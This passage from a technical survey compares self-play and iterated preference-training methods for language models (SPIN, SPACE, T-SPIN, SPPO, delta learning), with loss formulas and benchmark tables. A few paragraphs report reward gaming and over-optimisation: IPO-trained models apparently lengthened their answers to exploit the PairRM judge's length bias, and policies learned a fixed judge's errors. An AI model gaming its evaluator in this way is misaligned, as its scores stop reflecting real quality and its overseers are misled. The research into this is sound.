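| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | – |
| Start plus further imitation training | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 | – |
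| Start plus DPO | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | – |

Another pass of imitation training over the full UltraChat set made the model slightly worse. The DPO model was trained on about 62,000 new pairs evaluated by GPT-4, and SPIN overtook it in the second round without any such pairs. Running DPO after SPIN raised the average to 64.05, so the GPT-4 comparisons still helped. Generating fresh samples also helped, since extra passes over the first round's pairs never reached the second round's score.

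The gains were uneven. The MMLU score fell slightly, which suggests that SPIN improved how the model used its knowledge but added little to it.

The "human" answers in this experiment came from UltraChat, whose dialogues were generated by OpenAI's Turbo models. Chen and colleagues report this, although they also describe the demonstrations as human-annotated. SPIN itself did not use a stronger model, but its demonstrations came from one. The experiment therefore shows that SPIN can get more out of a fixed set of good answers, and is weaker evidence that a model can become strong without outside help.

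### The ceiling and the fading signal

The theorem also implies that training will not push a model beyond its demonstrations once it matches them perfectly, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target "inherently imposes a ceiling". *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, describes SPIN as imitation that recovers a policy at the level of the demonstrations. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* finds a similar limit in DPO generally. The quality of the chosen answers largely determines the result, and making the rejected answers worse adds little once the contrast is clear.

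The ceiling applies to the distribution of answers, so it does not necessarily limit the score on every test. A model may be capable of more mathematics than its demonstrations show, and learning to lay out its answers properly can reveal that ability.

The second limit is that the training signal fades as the samples come to resemble the demonstrations. The average update shrinks towards zero, but each pair still raises the probability of one text and lowers that of another, so a growing share of the signal is sampling noise. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the gain in the leaderboard average fell from 2.66 points in the first round to 0.19 in the fourth. They caused part of this slowdown deliberately by cutting the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 for the final one.

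Later experiments showed that scores under SPIN could fall as well as level off. A group at Nanjing University and Alibaba ran it for five rounds on two models in each of two papers. In three of the four runs, the average score peaked in the third round and then declined. In the other run, it peaked in the first round.

### When the rejected answer is better

SPIN rejects the model's answer without checking it, so it sometimes penalises an answer that is as good as the demonstration or better. This error is easy to measure for spreadsheet formulas, because a computer can run them. *FormulaSPIN* (Xie, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to turn questions about a table into formulas. In the first round, 71.4 per cent of the model's formulas matched the reference exactly and 83.9 per cent gave the same result, so 12.5 per cent were written differently but still gave the right result. These made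 up 44 per cent of the formulas that differed from the reference, and the share rose to 51 per cent by the fourth round as the model improved.

(These figures may slightly overstate the problem, because a wrong formula can give the right result on one table by chance.)

Some of the references were also poor. Xie inspected 500 of them and found that about 18 per cent could be shorter or more idiomatic. One reference added five cells individually where the model had used a single SUM. Under plain SPIN, the SUM version could be the rejected answer in one example and the chosen answer in another.

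To address this, Xie runs each formula before training. A formula that gives a wrong result gets full weight as a rejected answer, while a correct but different formula gets a weight between 0 and 0.25, which rises as real errors become rarer. Xie leaves out exact copies and formulas that fail to run.

| Training | Exact match with reference | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 68.2% | 81.1% |
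| Plain SPIN | 70.6% | 82.4% |
| Correct alternatives ignored | 70.1% | 86.9% |
| Correct alternatives given a small, varying weight | 74.9% | 87.1% |

Simply ignoring correct alternatives produced almost all of the gain in correct results. The varying weight mainly helped the model match the wording of the references, including the clumsy ones. But this remedy again requires an outside judge, the program that runs the formulas. Essays and advice have no equivalent test, so a developer using SPIN on open-ended text can't tell how many of the rejected answers should have won.

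### Why both probabilities can fall

SPIN may make the demonstration less likely even when it is the better answer. Its loss, like DPO's, allows outcome B from the earlier example, in which both probabilities fall but the rejected answer's falls faster. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) calls this *probability displacement* and cites eleven papers that report it in DPO.

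The gap between the chosen and rejected answers is measured in log probability, so a small change in probability affects it more when the answer is less likely. If the chosen answer has probability 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, taking a small amount of probability from the rejected answer widens the gap five times as much as adding that amount to the chosen one. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) identifies this asymmetry in the DPO loss.

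Shared parameters add to the problem because lowering the probability of one answer tends to lower the probability of a similar one, such as an answer that opens with the same disclaimer and differs only in a few later words. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives this effect. In its training run, the chosen answer's log-probability rose slowly and then fell, while the rejected answer's fell throughout.

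SPIN is particularly prone to lowering the probability of the demonstrations, because its samples are meant to become more like them. It also resets the reference model every round. If a demonstration's probability halves in one round, the next round measures changes from the lower value, and nothing in the loss restores the earlier one.

### SPACE: scoring each answer separately

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, observed this decline during SPIN's first round. The demonstrations' log-ratios fell, and the gap grew only because those of the model's samples fell faster. Their alternative uses *noise contrastive estimation*, a statistical method that learns a distribution by telling real data apart from artificial samples. Each answer gets its own yes-or-no question: did it come from the demonstrations or from the previous model? With equal numbers of each, the loss is

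$$L_{\text{SPACE}} = -\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right) - \log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}\right)$$

The first term rewards raising the demonstration's probability, and the second rewards lowering the sample's. The earlier DPO example shows this difference when the previous model is the reference.

| | Chosen | Rejected | DPO or SPIN loss ($\beta = 0.5$) | SPACE loss |
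|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Outcome A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.811 |
| Outcome B | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.405 | 1.216 |

SPIN's loss is the same for both outcomes, but SPACE's is clearly lower for outcome A. Outcome B still has a lower SPACE loss than the starting point, so SPACE discourages the joint fall but doesn't rule it out.

Wang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and the same Zephyr model for five rounds on 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks.

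| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Mistral, SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| Zephyr, SPIN | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| Zephyr, SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |

SPACE improved in every round on both models. On Zephyr, its advantage is small if the developer stops SPIN at its best round, where SPIN scores 48.25 against SPACE's 49.00. On Mistral, about three quarters of SPACE's total gain came from GSM8K, TruthfulQA and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a minimum word count. Self-play versions of two other losses based on gaps, IPO and SimPO, also failed to improve steadily.

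Generating more samples per demonstration helped only at first. Mistral's average after the first round was 51.25 with three samples and 50.18 with one, but both settings had reached 51.83 by the third round. Seven samples did no better, and increased the time for a round from about 4 hours to more than 18. As with SPIN, extra passes over the first round's data gave worse results than a second round with new samples.

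Noisy updates and falling probabilities explain SPIN's decline more convincingly than the cause Wang and colleagues give for its instability. They argue that SPIN's loss becomes constant when samples match demonstrations, so that any policy is equally good. That is true if each sample repeats its demonstration word for word. But when samples and demonstrations are different texts from the same distribution, the loss still has its minimum at the current policy, as Chen and colleagues' theorem shows. Wang and colleagues also prove that SPACE stays at the demonstrations' distribution once it gets there, but in theory SPIN does too.

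In SPACE's own measurements, the demonstrations' log-ratios rose in the first round but stayed around zero in the next two, while those of the model's samples kept falling. In the later rounds, then, SPACE mostly kept the demonstrations from becoming less likely rather than making them more likely.

### T-SPIN: adding the initial model's answers

The same group's other method keeps a permanent record of where training began. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, introduce T-SPIN, which compares three answers to each prompt: the demonstration $y$, a sample $y'$ from the previous version, and a sample $y_0$ that the initial model wrote before training. With the default settings, the loss is

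$$L_{\text{T-SPIN}} = -\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}\right) - w\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}\right)$$

Wang and colleagues call the second term the historical advantage. Its weight $w$ is 0 in the first round, when $y'$ and $y_0$ come from the same model, and 0.1 afterwards. The term still provides a signal when the samples become hard to distinguish from the demonstrations.

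The initial model's answers are an anchor in that they never change, but this term pushes the policy away from them, whereas a KL penalty to a fixed reference policy holds it near its starting point. Using this term also assumes that newer answers are better than the initial ones. If a round made the model worse, the term would still favour the worse answers.

T-SPIN also drops the reference policy, so it compares the answers' probabilities directly. Wang and colleagues found that in SPIN's second round on Zephyr, the demonstration had the higher log-ratio in nearly half of the examples, and so counted as ahead in training, even though the model gave its own sample a higher probability. Under T-SPIN, demonstrations stayed more probable than samples on average.

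SPIN's fixed-point theorem does not carry over to T-SPIN, because T-SPIN removes the reference. Suppose the demonstrations favour A over B by 80 to 20 and the model already matches them. Pairs with A as the demonstration and B as the sample are then as common as the reverse, so the first term of T-SPIN's loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. A SPIN model trained on the same pairs would stay at 80 to 20. The case for T-SPIN therefore depends on its experimental results.

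The experiments again used 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations, with a slightly different set of ten benchmarks.

| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Zephyr, T-SPIN without historical term | 38.56 | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| Zephyr, T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
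| Mistral, SPIN | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| Mistral, T-SPIN | 42.51 | 42.71 | 43.32 | 43.56 | 44.90 | 45.02 |

Removing the historical term lowered the average by 1.7 points by the fifth round. Restoring a reference policy while keeping all three answers also lowered the average in every round. Adding the historical term and dropping the reference policy therefore both seem to improve on SPIN, at least on Zephyr, the model Wang and colleagues used for these ablations.

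They also report that T-SPIN matches or beats imitation training with a quarter of the demonstrations. The Zephyr result is poor evidence for this, because that model had already learned from the full set of 200,000 dialogues before T-SPIN began. The Mistral result is fairer evidence. Imitation training on all 200,000 dialogues brought that model to a score of 44.17, and T-SPIN passed this in its fourth round with 50,000 dialogues. T-SPIN therefore needed fewer demonstrations, but it required several rounds of generation and training.

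Much of T-SPIN's gain on Zephyr came from better-formed answers. GSM8K and IFEval account for 88 per cent of the total improvement, with IFEval rising from 2.8 to 31.1. One prompt is a request for a thank-you card to an organisation that helped in a crisis. The initial model lists ten questions about the organisation, and after three rounds of T-SPIN it writes a letter much like the demonstration.

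The results don't establish whether SPACE or T-SPIN is better. On Mistral, the two methods' final averages across the eight benchmarks that both papers use are almost equal, at 50.8 for SPACE and 51.0 for T-SPIN. On Zephyr, T-SPIN leads by 48.9 to 47.1, and nearly all of that gap comes from a 14-point lead on IFEval. But the two papers' IFEval scores for plain SPIN, with the same model and number of demonstrations, differ by 11 points in the fifth round.

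## Experiments in which both answers come from the model and a separate judge decides

Unlike SPIN, Wu and colleagues' SPPO uses no demonstrations. The policy writes every answer, and PairRM, a small preference model, judges which ones are better. PairRM stays fixed throughout training, so the policy can't change how its answers are judged, but PairRM's mistakes directly affect the training signal.

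### How SPPO turns win rates into a loss

In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes five answers to each prompt, and PairRM estimates the probability that each answer beats each of the others. An answer's estimated win rate $\hat P$ is the average of these probabilities, counting one half for the comparison with itself. SPPO keeps only the answers with the highest and lowest scores. The loss for each of them is

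$$L_{\text{SPPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\left[\hat P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac12\right]\right)^2$$

This is an ordinary regression. The target for the log-ratio is the answer's win rate minus one half, multiplied by $\eta$, so training raises the probability of answers that win more than half the time, lowers the probability of those that win less often, and leaves the rest unchanged.

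Suppose the best of five answers beats the other four with probabilities 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Its win rate averages 0.7 when we include 0.5 for the comparison with itself. Wu and colleagues set $\eta$ to 1,000, so the target is $1{,}000 \times (0.7 - 0.5) = 200$. If the worst answer has a win rate of 0.3, its target is −200.

A target of 200 means multiplying the answer's probability by $e^{200}$, which is usually impossible. If the policy gives each token of a 400-token answer a probability of 0.7, the log-probability of the whole answer is about −143, so it can rise by at most 143 before reaching its maximum of zero. In practice the target controls how strongly training changes the answer's probability. Wu and colleagues stop each round after one pass over the prompts.

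The one half in the loss is also an approximation. The exact exponential update subtracts $\log Z_t(x)$, the logarithm of the rescaling constant, which SPPO replaces with $\eta/2$, or 500. If the other three answers in the example have win rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the true value estimated from the five samples is about 698. The exact targets would be about 1.6 for the best answer and −398 for the worst, so the exact update would mostly lower the probability of bad answers. Wu and colleagues show that $\eta/2$ is right for a very large set of answers when preferences between them are decided by coin flips, whereas a value close to $\eta$ is right when the answers have a consistent ranking. They chose the lower value partly because human preferences can be inconsistent.

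*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* also argues that SPPO avoids a weakness of DPO, whose loss can fall while both answers become less likely. SPPO should prevent this by giving each answer its own target, but the protection depends on $\eta$. The table uses outcomes A and B from the earlier DPO example.

| | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | SPPO loss, targets of ±1 | SPPO loss, targets of ±200 |
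|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 80,000 |
| Outcome A | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.19 | 79,446 |
| Outcome B | −0.69 | −2.08 | 4.03 | 79,450 |

With small targets, outcome B is worse than not training. With targets of ±200, both outcomes are so far from the targets that their losses are almost equal, much as under DPO. At the setting Wu and colleagues used, separate targets therefore do little to keep both answers' probabilities from falling together until the log-ratios become large.

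### The 2024 results, and what repeated DPO lost

Wu and colleagues started from two models that could already follow instructions, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took about 60,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection, discarded the supplied answers, and used a third of the prompts in each of three rounds. The judge, PairRM, has only 0.4 billion parameters and was trained on human preference data.

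The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 17.11 to 28.53 per cent for Mistral and from 22.92 to 38.77 per cent for Llama. All three models are now old. Even in 2024, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored higher than an early version of GPT-4, which had 35.3 per cent. This suggests that the test measures something narrower than general ability.

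The length correction is also imperfect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23 to 29 per cent when only the length requested in the prompt changed. That difference is larger than SPPO's gain on Mistral between the first round and the third.

The comparison with repeated DPO and IPO is more informative because all three methods used the same prompts and judge. These are the results for Mistral, with GSM8K shown separately from the average of the six leaderboard benchmarks.

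| Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Six-benchmark average | GSM8K | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.11 | 65.74 | 41.93 | 1,676 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.81 | 65.62 | 40.33 | 1,723 |
| DPO, round 3 | 22.30 | 64.52 | 32.30 | 2,189 |
| IPO, round 1 | 23.78 | 66.52 | 43.75 | 1,693 |
| IPO, round 3 | 20.06 | 64.72 | 37.45 | 2,760 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79 | 66.67 | 43.82 | 1,855 |
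| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53 | 66.40 | 42.68 | 2,163 |

PairRM preferred each new version to the one before it under all three methods, but DPO's GSM8K score fell by almost ten points, and IPO's AlpacaEval score fell in both later rounds. In the last round PairRM preferred the IPO model to the SPPO model, although the IPO model scored more than eight points lower on AlpacaEval. Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers. The answer lengths in the table fit this explanation, and if it is correct, this is a clear case of reward gaming.

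The hyperparameters may have contributed, because Wu and colleagues chose them for each method by PairRM's win rate on held-out prompts, which would favour any setting that exploited PairRM. A model from Snorkel AI, also trained with three rounds of DPO using PairRM, reached 26.39 on AlpacaEval and a benchmark average of 66.31, but its GSM8K score still fell, to 36.77.

SPPO was steadier, but its scores also fell at times. Its benchmark average peaked in the second round at 66.75, and its score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, was below the starting model's for two rounds before ending slightly above it. The quality of the win-rate estimate seems to matter little. When Wu and colleagues estimated each win rate from the selected pair alone, the final AlpacaEval score was 28.26, compared with 28.53 when they used all five answers.

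### Confident verdicts on near-identical answers

SPPO's updates depend on how confident the judge is as well as which answer it prefers, so an overconfident judge makes the updates too large. In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared PairRM's confidence with how similar the two answers were in meaning. They measured similarity with an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. PairRM often strongly preferred one answer even when the similarity was above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same pattern appeared with two other embedding models.

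If two answers give the same advice and differ only in the opening sentence, and PairRM's comparisons give them win rates of 0.9 and 0.1, their targets are 400 and −400. The upward and downward pushes largely cancel on the shared text, leaving a strong push towards one opening sentence and away from the other. The policy therefore learns a phrase that PairRM happened to rate higher. The problem probably grows over the rounds, since a policy that has lost variety will produce more near-identical pairs.

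Chen and colleagues' repair shrinks each verdict towards a tie according to the similarity $S$ of the pair:

$$\hat P_c = \tfrac12 + (1 - S)\left(\hat P - \tfrac12\right)$$

At $S = 0.95$, a win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.52, and the target falls from 400 to 20. At $S = 0.2$, the same win rate becomes 0.82, and the target falls only to 320. Only a similarity of exactly 1 produces a full tie. The corrected probabilities for the two orders of a pair still add up to one, so the convergence theorem for self-play applies, but to the game defined by the corrected judge.

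A second change penalizes the policy when its internal representations of the two answers are too similar. Chen and colleagues worry that a policy trained on many near-ties would lose the ability to tell answers apart.

They tested each change separately on Llama 3 8B, using a configuration of the AlpacaEval judge that gives higher scores than the one Wu and colleagues used.

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
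|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 35.69 | 42.24 | 44.79 |
| With corrected win rates | 38.39 | 43.91 | 46.16 |
| With the representation penalty | 37.01 | 43.79 | 45.20 |
| With both | 38.18 | 44.77 | 47.46 |

Under the original configuration, the full method scored 40.95 against SPPO's 38.77. Its answers were also longer, at 2,287 characters on average against 2,066.

Chen and colleagues say that plain SPPO leads to degeneration, which is a strong word for their evidence. Over three rounds, the Llama model's score on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, fell from 31.0 to 29.8, and its MT-Bench score fell from 8.01 to 7.93, while its AlpacaEval scores kept rising. With the repair, Arena-Hard rose from 30.0 to 31.5 and MT-Bench from 8.03 to 8.22. Arena-Hard and MT-Bench moved in the same direction in both cases, but the differences are small.

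It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from handling near-identical pairs. Two answers to one prompt from one model usually have much in common, so the formula shrinks most targets, and a smaller step might have helped by itself. A run of plain SPPO with a lower $\eta$ would help separate these explanations.

The correction has a weakness in mathematics and code, where a single minus sign can make an answer wrong while barely changing its embedding. The formula would then reduce the weight of a judgment that should count fully. It can't reverse the judgment, though, and the corrected Llama model scored 78.9 per cent on GSM8K, slightly above SPPO's 78.2. The correction adds about five seconds to a round that takes 66 minutes.

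### Prompts that produce poor pairs

Some prompts seem to produce less useful comparisons than others. Xiao, Kim and colleagues studied this in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025), using a single round of DPO on the model's own samples. They again took prompts from UltraFeedback and used a fixed reward model with eight billion parameters as the judge.

They defined a prompt's difficulty as the average reward of ten samples from the model, with a lower average meaning a harder prompt. They then drew five answers per prompt and paired the highest-scoring one with the lowest. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

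| Training prompts | Tulu 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.10 | 17.63 | 23.75 |
| Hardest quarter | 24.23 | 25.96 | 34.31 |
| Same number of easier prompts, average of three runs | 29.53 | 28.62 | 34.76 |
| All prompts | 34.37 | 29.24 | – |
| Random 30 per cent | 33.48 | 27.88 | – |
| Easiest 30 per cent | 38.89 | 31.43 | – |

Training on hard prompts still improved the models, but less than training on the same number of easier ones. Training on the easiest 30 per cent of prompts beat training on all of them. It also raised Arena-Hard scores, from 38.8 to 40.1 for Tulu and from 21.2 to 23.1 for Mistral. For Llama 3.1, the strongest of the three starting models, hard and easier prompts worked almost equally well.

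An obvious explanation is that all five answers to a hard prompt are bad, so the chosen one is only the least bad. Xiao and colleagues tested this on Tulu by replacing the chosen answers to hard prompts with better ones. Using the best of 20 samples gave AlpacaEval scores of 33.6 and 33.2, depending on how many prompts were changed, compared with 34.4 for ordinary training on all the prompts. Taking the chosen answers from the much larger Llama 3 70B gave 34.4 in one run and 26.1 in another. Training on easy prompts first and hard ones later scored 33.8.

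These failures don't justify Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that the limit is the model's capacity and not poor chosen answers. Even twenty samples from a model that can't solve a problem may contain no good answer, and answers from Llama 3 70B differ from Tulu's in style as well as quality. The reward model may also be less accurate on hard prompts, in which case some pairs would have the worse answer marked as chosen.

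The measure of difficulty may also be unreliable, because reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt would change none of the predicted preferences, but it would make the prompt look easier. Xiao and colleagues do have evidence that average scores reflect difficulty. On a sample of 800 prompts, GPT-4o's difficulty ratings fell into the same quarter as the averages more than 85 per cent of the time, and a second reward model ranked the prompts similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

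The 30 per cent figure needs independent confirmation, because Xiao and colleagues found it by comparing AlpacaEval scores for several percentages. Arena-Hard provides a partial check. A developer who drops the hardest 70 per cent of prompts also gives up teaching the model to answer them, and neither benchmark is designed to measure that loss.

### What a fixed judge protects against

If the judge is separate and fixed, training the policy doesn't change how answers are judged. PairRM would rank the same pair the same way in round three as in round one, so a developer can use it to compare every version of the policy with the frozen starting model.

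But the judge also keeps making the same errors, and the policy can learn more of them in each round. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes how these errors can build up in repeated DPO. Mistaken preferences distort the policy, which then becomes the reference for the next round, so the next loss measures changes from a distorted starting point. PairRM's constant preference for length was enough to make IPO's answers 65 per cent longer.

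Wu and colleagues offer one check for this kind of over-optimisation. They had the final Mistral model write 16 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt and used PairRM to pick the best. The score rose from 28.53 to 32.13, so selecting with PairRM still improved the answers. This 3.6-point gain was smaller than the 5.3 points the same procedure had added to the starting model's score, so either selection by PairRM had less left to add or the samples had become more alike.

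When Tang and colleagues ran SPPO on Mistral for up to nine rounds, performance peaked at the third and then declined, so stopping after three rounds may have been lucky. They also added penalties for moving away from a frozen reference policy, which raised the score and made the answers more varied. With the penalties, the overlap between 16 answers to the same prompt fell over three rounds, whereas under plain SPPO it rose slightly. On Llama 3 8B, a penalty with PairRM as the judge worked about as well as plain SPPO with an 8-billion-parameter preference model, which suggests that the penalty can make up for some of the judge's weakness.

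Repeated training against one reward model doesn't always do visible harm. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found no consistent sign of reward gaming in its DPO experiments, with only small changes on GSM8K and MMLU. Those stable scores suggest that the model kept the abilities the tests measure, but the tests don't measure padding or flattery.

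The alternative is to retrain the judge on the policy's latest answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) estimates the benefit with a formula fitted to earlier experiments. If training moves the policy a total distance $d$ from its starting point, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, and the developer splits that distance equally among $k$ rounds with a new reward model in each, the true score is

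$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, not the earlier settings with the same letters. The $-\beta \log d$ term reduces the benefit of moving further away, and retraining offsets part of that reduction. Four rounds add about $1.39\,\beta d$ to the score. Retraining does not correct errors included in $\alpha$, such as the tendency of any noisy score to favour lucky answers. The formula assumes that both constants stay the same in every round, and it must fail for very large $k$, since otherwise the true score would grow without limit.

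Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining over four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters and most of their reward models had 70 million. A fixed 7-billion-parameter reward model took the place of human judges. The gap between the trained reward model's scores and the fixed model's scores narrowed each round but never closed, and the gains were small after the third round. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked better than using only the newest, which agrees with Gauthier and colleagues' simulations of a reward model that forgets.

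A better judge did not reliably fix a policy that had already learned to exploit the previous judge. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the latest policy, as SPPO does, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. Restarting from the original model in every round was the most reliable approach, although it keeps only the improved judge and discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds.

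## Experiments with answers from other networks

When a policy generates both answers in a pair, as in SPPO, even the better one may be poor. Another network can supply answers that the policy would rarely generate. A stronger network is the obvious choice because its answers are better, but experiments since 2025 suggest that weak networks can be useful too.

### Learning from the difference between two answers

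Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a preference pair can improve a model even when neither answer is better than what the model already writes. Imitating the chosen answer would not help the model and might make it worse, but the difference in quality between that answer and a still weaker one (the "delta") may point towards improvement.

Geng and colleagues tested this using the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, used 5.9 headings on average. They trained copies of it on answers with only two or three.

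| Training | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitating answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to another answer with 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation pulled the model towards the number of headings in the examples, whereas DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the two answers in a pair. A pair like this sets no limit on how far the model moves, and the DPO-trained model went far past both answers, turning almost every word into a heading.

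Another test measured general quality on eight benchmarks, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9. Training it to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family raised the average to 64.3, even though the preferred answers were no better than what it already produced. Training it to imitate its own answers instead lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered it to 63.2. These differences are small, but each is in the direction that the hypothesis predicts.

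### Pairs from small models

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been through imitation training but not preference training. Its developers had built their preference data by having GPT-4o judge answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used no judge. They took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from a smaller model in the same family. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

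| Preference data | Score of the model behind the chosen answers | Tülu's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several models | 63.0 |

The best small pair matched the original data. The 1.5B result is more striking in one way, because Tülu gained 2.1 points from a model that scored 11.4 points lower.

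Some of the training was ordinary teaching by a better model, which the averages don't show. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, about twice Tülu's 31.2, so its chosen answers were not weak in mathematics. The result on GSM8K is harder to explain this way. Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 on it, slightly below Tülu's 76.0, yet training on the Llama pairs raised Tülu to 81.5.

Using model size in place of a judge worked well. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5 per cent of the best-performing pairs. Training on GPT-4o's verdicts instead gave an average score of 62.9, slightly lower than with the rule.

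Geng and colleagues also compared DPO with imitation across the Qwen 2.5 family. Imitation helped only when the Qwen model was stronger than Tülu. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model helped more than imitating even the 72B model. However, Tülu had already imitated answers from people and from GPT-4o, which may have left little for more imitation to add.

Results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which the gains levelled off. Two of the 21 combinations made Tülu worse, and both took their chosen answers from the 72B model and their rejected answers from another large model (32B or 14B). The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell during training, as they can under SPIN. When the rejected answer is much better than anything the policy writes, lowering its probability may hurt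 the policy more than learning from the small difference between the two answers helps it.

### Why two weak teachers can be enough

To explain these results, Geng and colleagues analyse logistic regression, a much simpler model. Each input is a random point in a space of $d$ dimensions. A classifier is an arrow in that space, and it labels a point by which side of the plane perpendicular to the arrow the point is on. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between it and the correct arrow, $\theta^*$.

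Let $\theta_0$ be the student, $\theta_c$ the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the weaker one, all scaled to length one, and let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of their angles with $\theta^*$. Training raises the probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the weaker teacher's label. When the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel. On average, the student moves along

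$$v = \theta_c - \theta_r$$

The component of $v$ in the correct direction is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the chosen labels come from the better teacher, however bad both teachers are. But $v$ also contains the teachers' errors. A small enough step improves the student if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of $\theta_0$ and $v$ at right angles to $\theta^*$. The right-hand side is large when the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. In a space with many dimensions, errors in random directions are almost at right angles to each other, so this term is usually small. For a student with 80 per cent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 per cent, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90 per cent of teacher pairs satisfy the condition when $d$ exceeds 2,000.

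The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. In this example, if all three models' errors are exactly at right angles to one another, the best point along $v$ has an accuracy of only 80.2 per cent. Training must also stop early, because if it continues indefinitely, the student's arrow turns towards $v$ and its accuracy falls to 57 per cent, below that of either teacher.

The result also depends on the teachers' errors pointing in random directions. Language models learn from similar text, so they probably share many errors, and a large model differs from a smaller one from the same family in its tendencies as well as its quality. The analysis makes it plausible that weak pairs can help a stronger student, but it doesn't explain a gain of six points.

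### Delta learning in OLMo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used the idea in its open model OLMo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes using 200,000 prompts to train the version that writes out its reasoning before answering. The chosen answers came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B. A development version with seven billion parameters averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks before this stage. Training it to imitate the chosen answers lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO raised it to 72.9.

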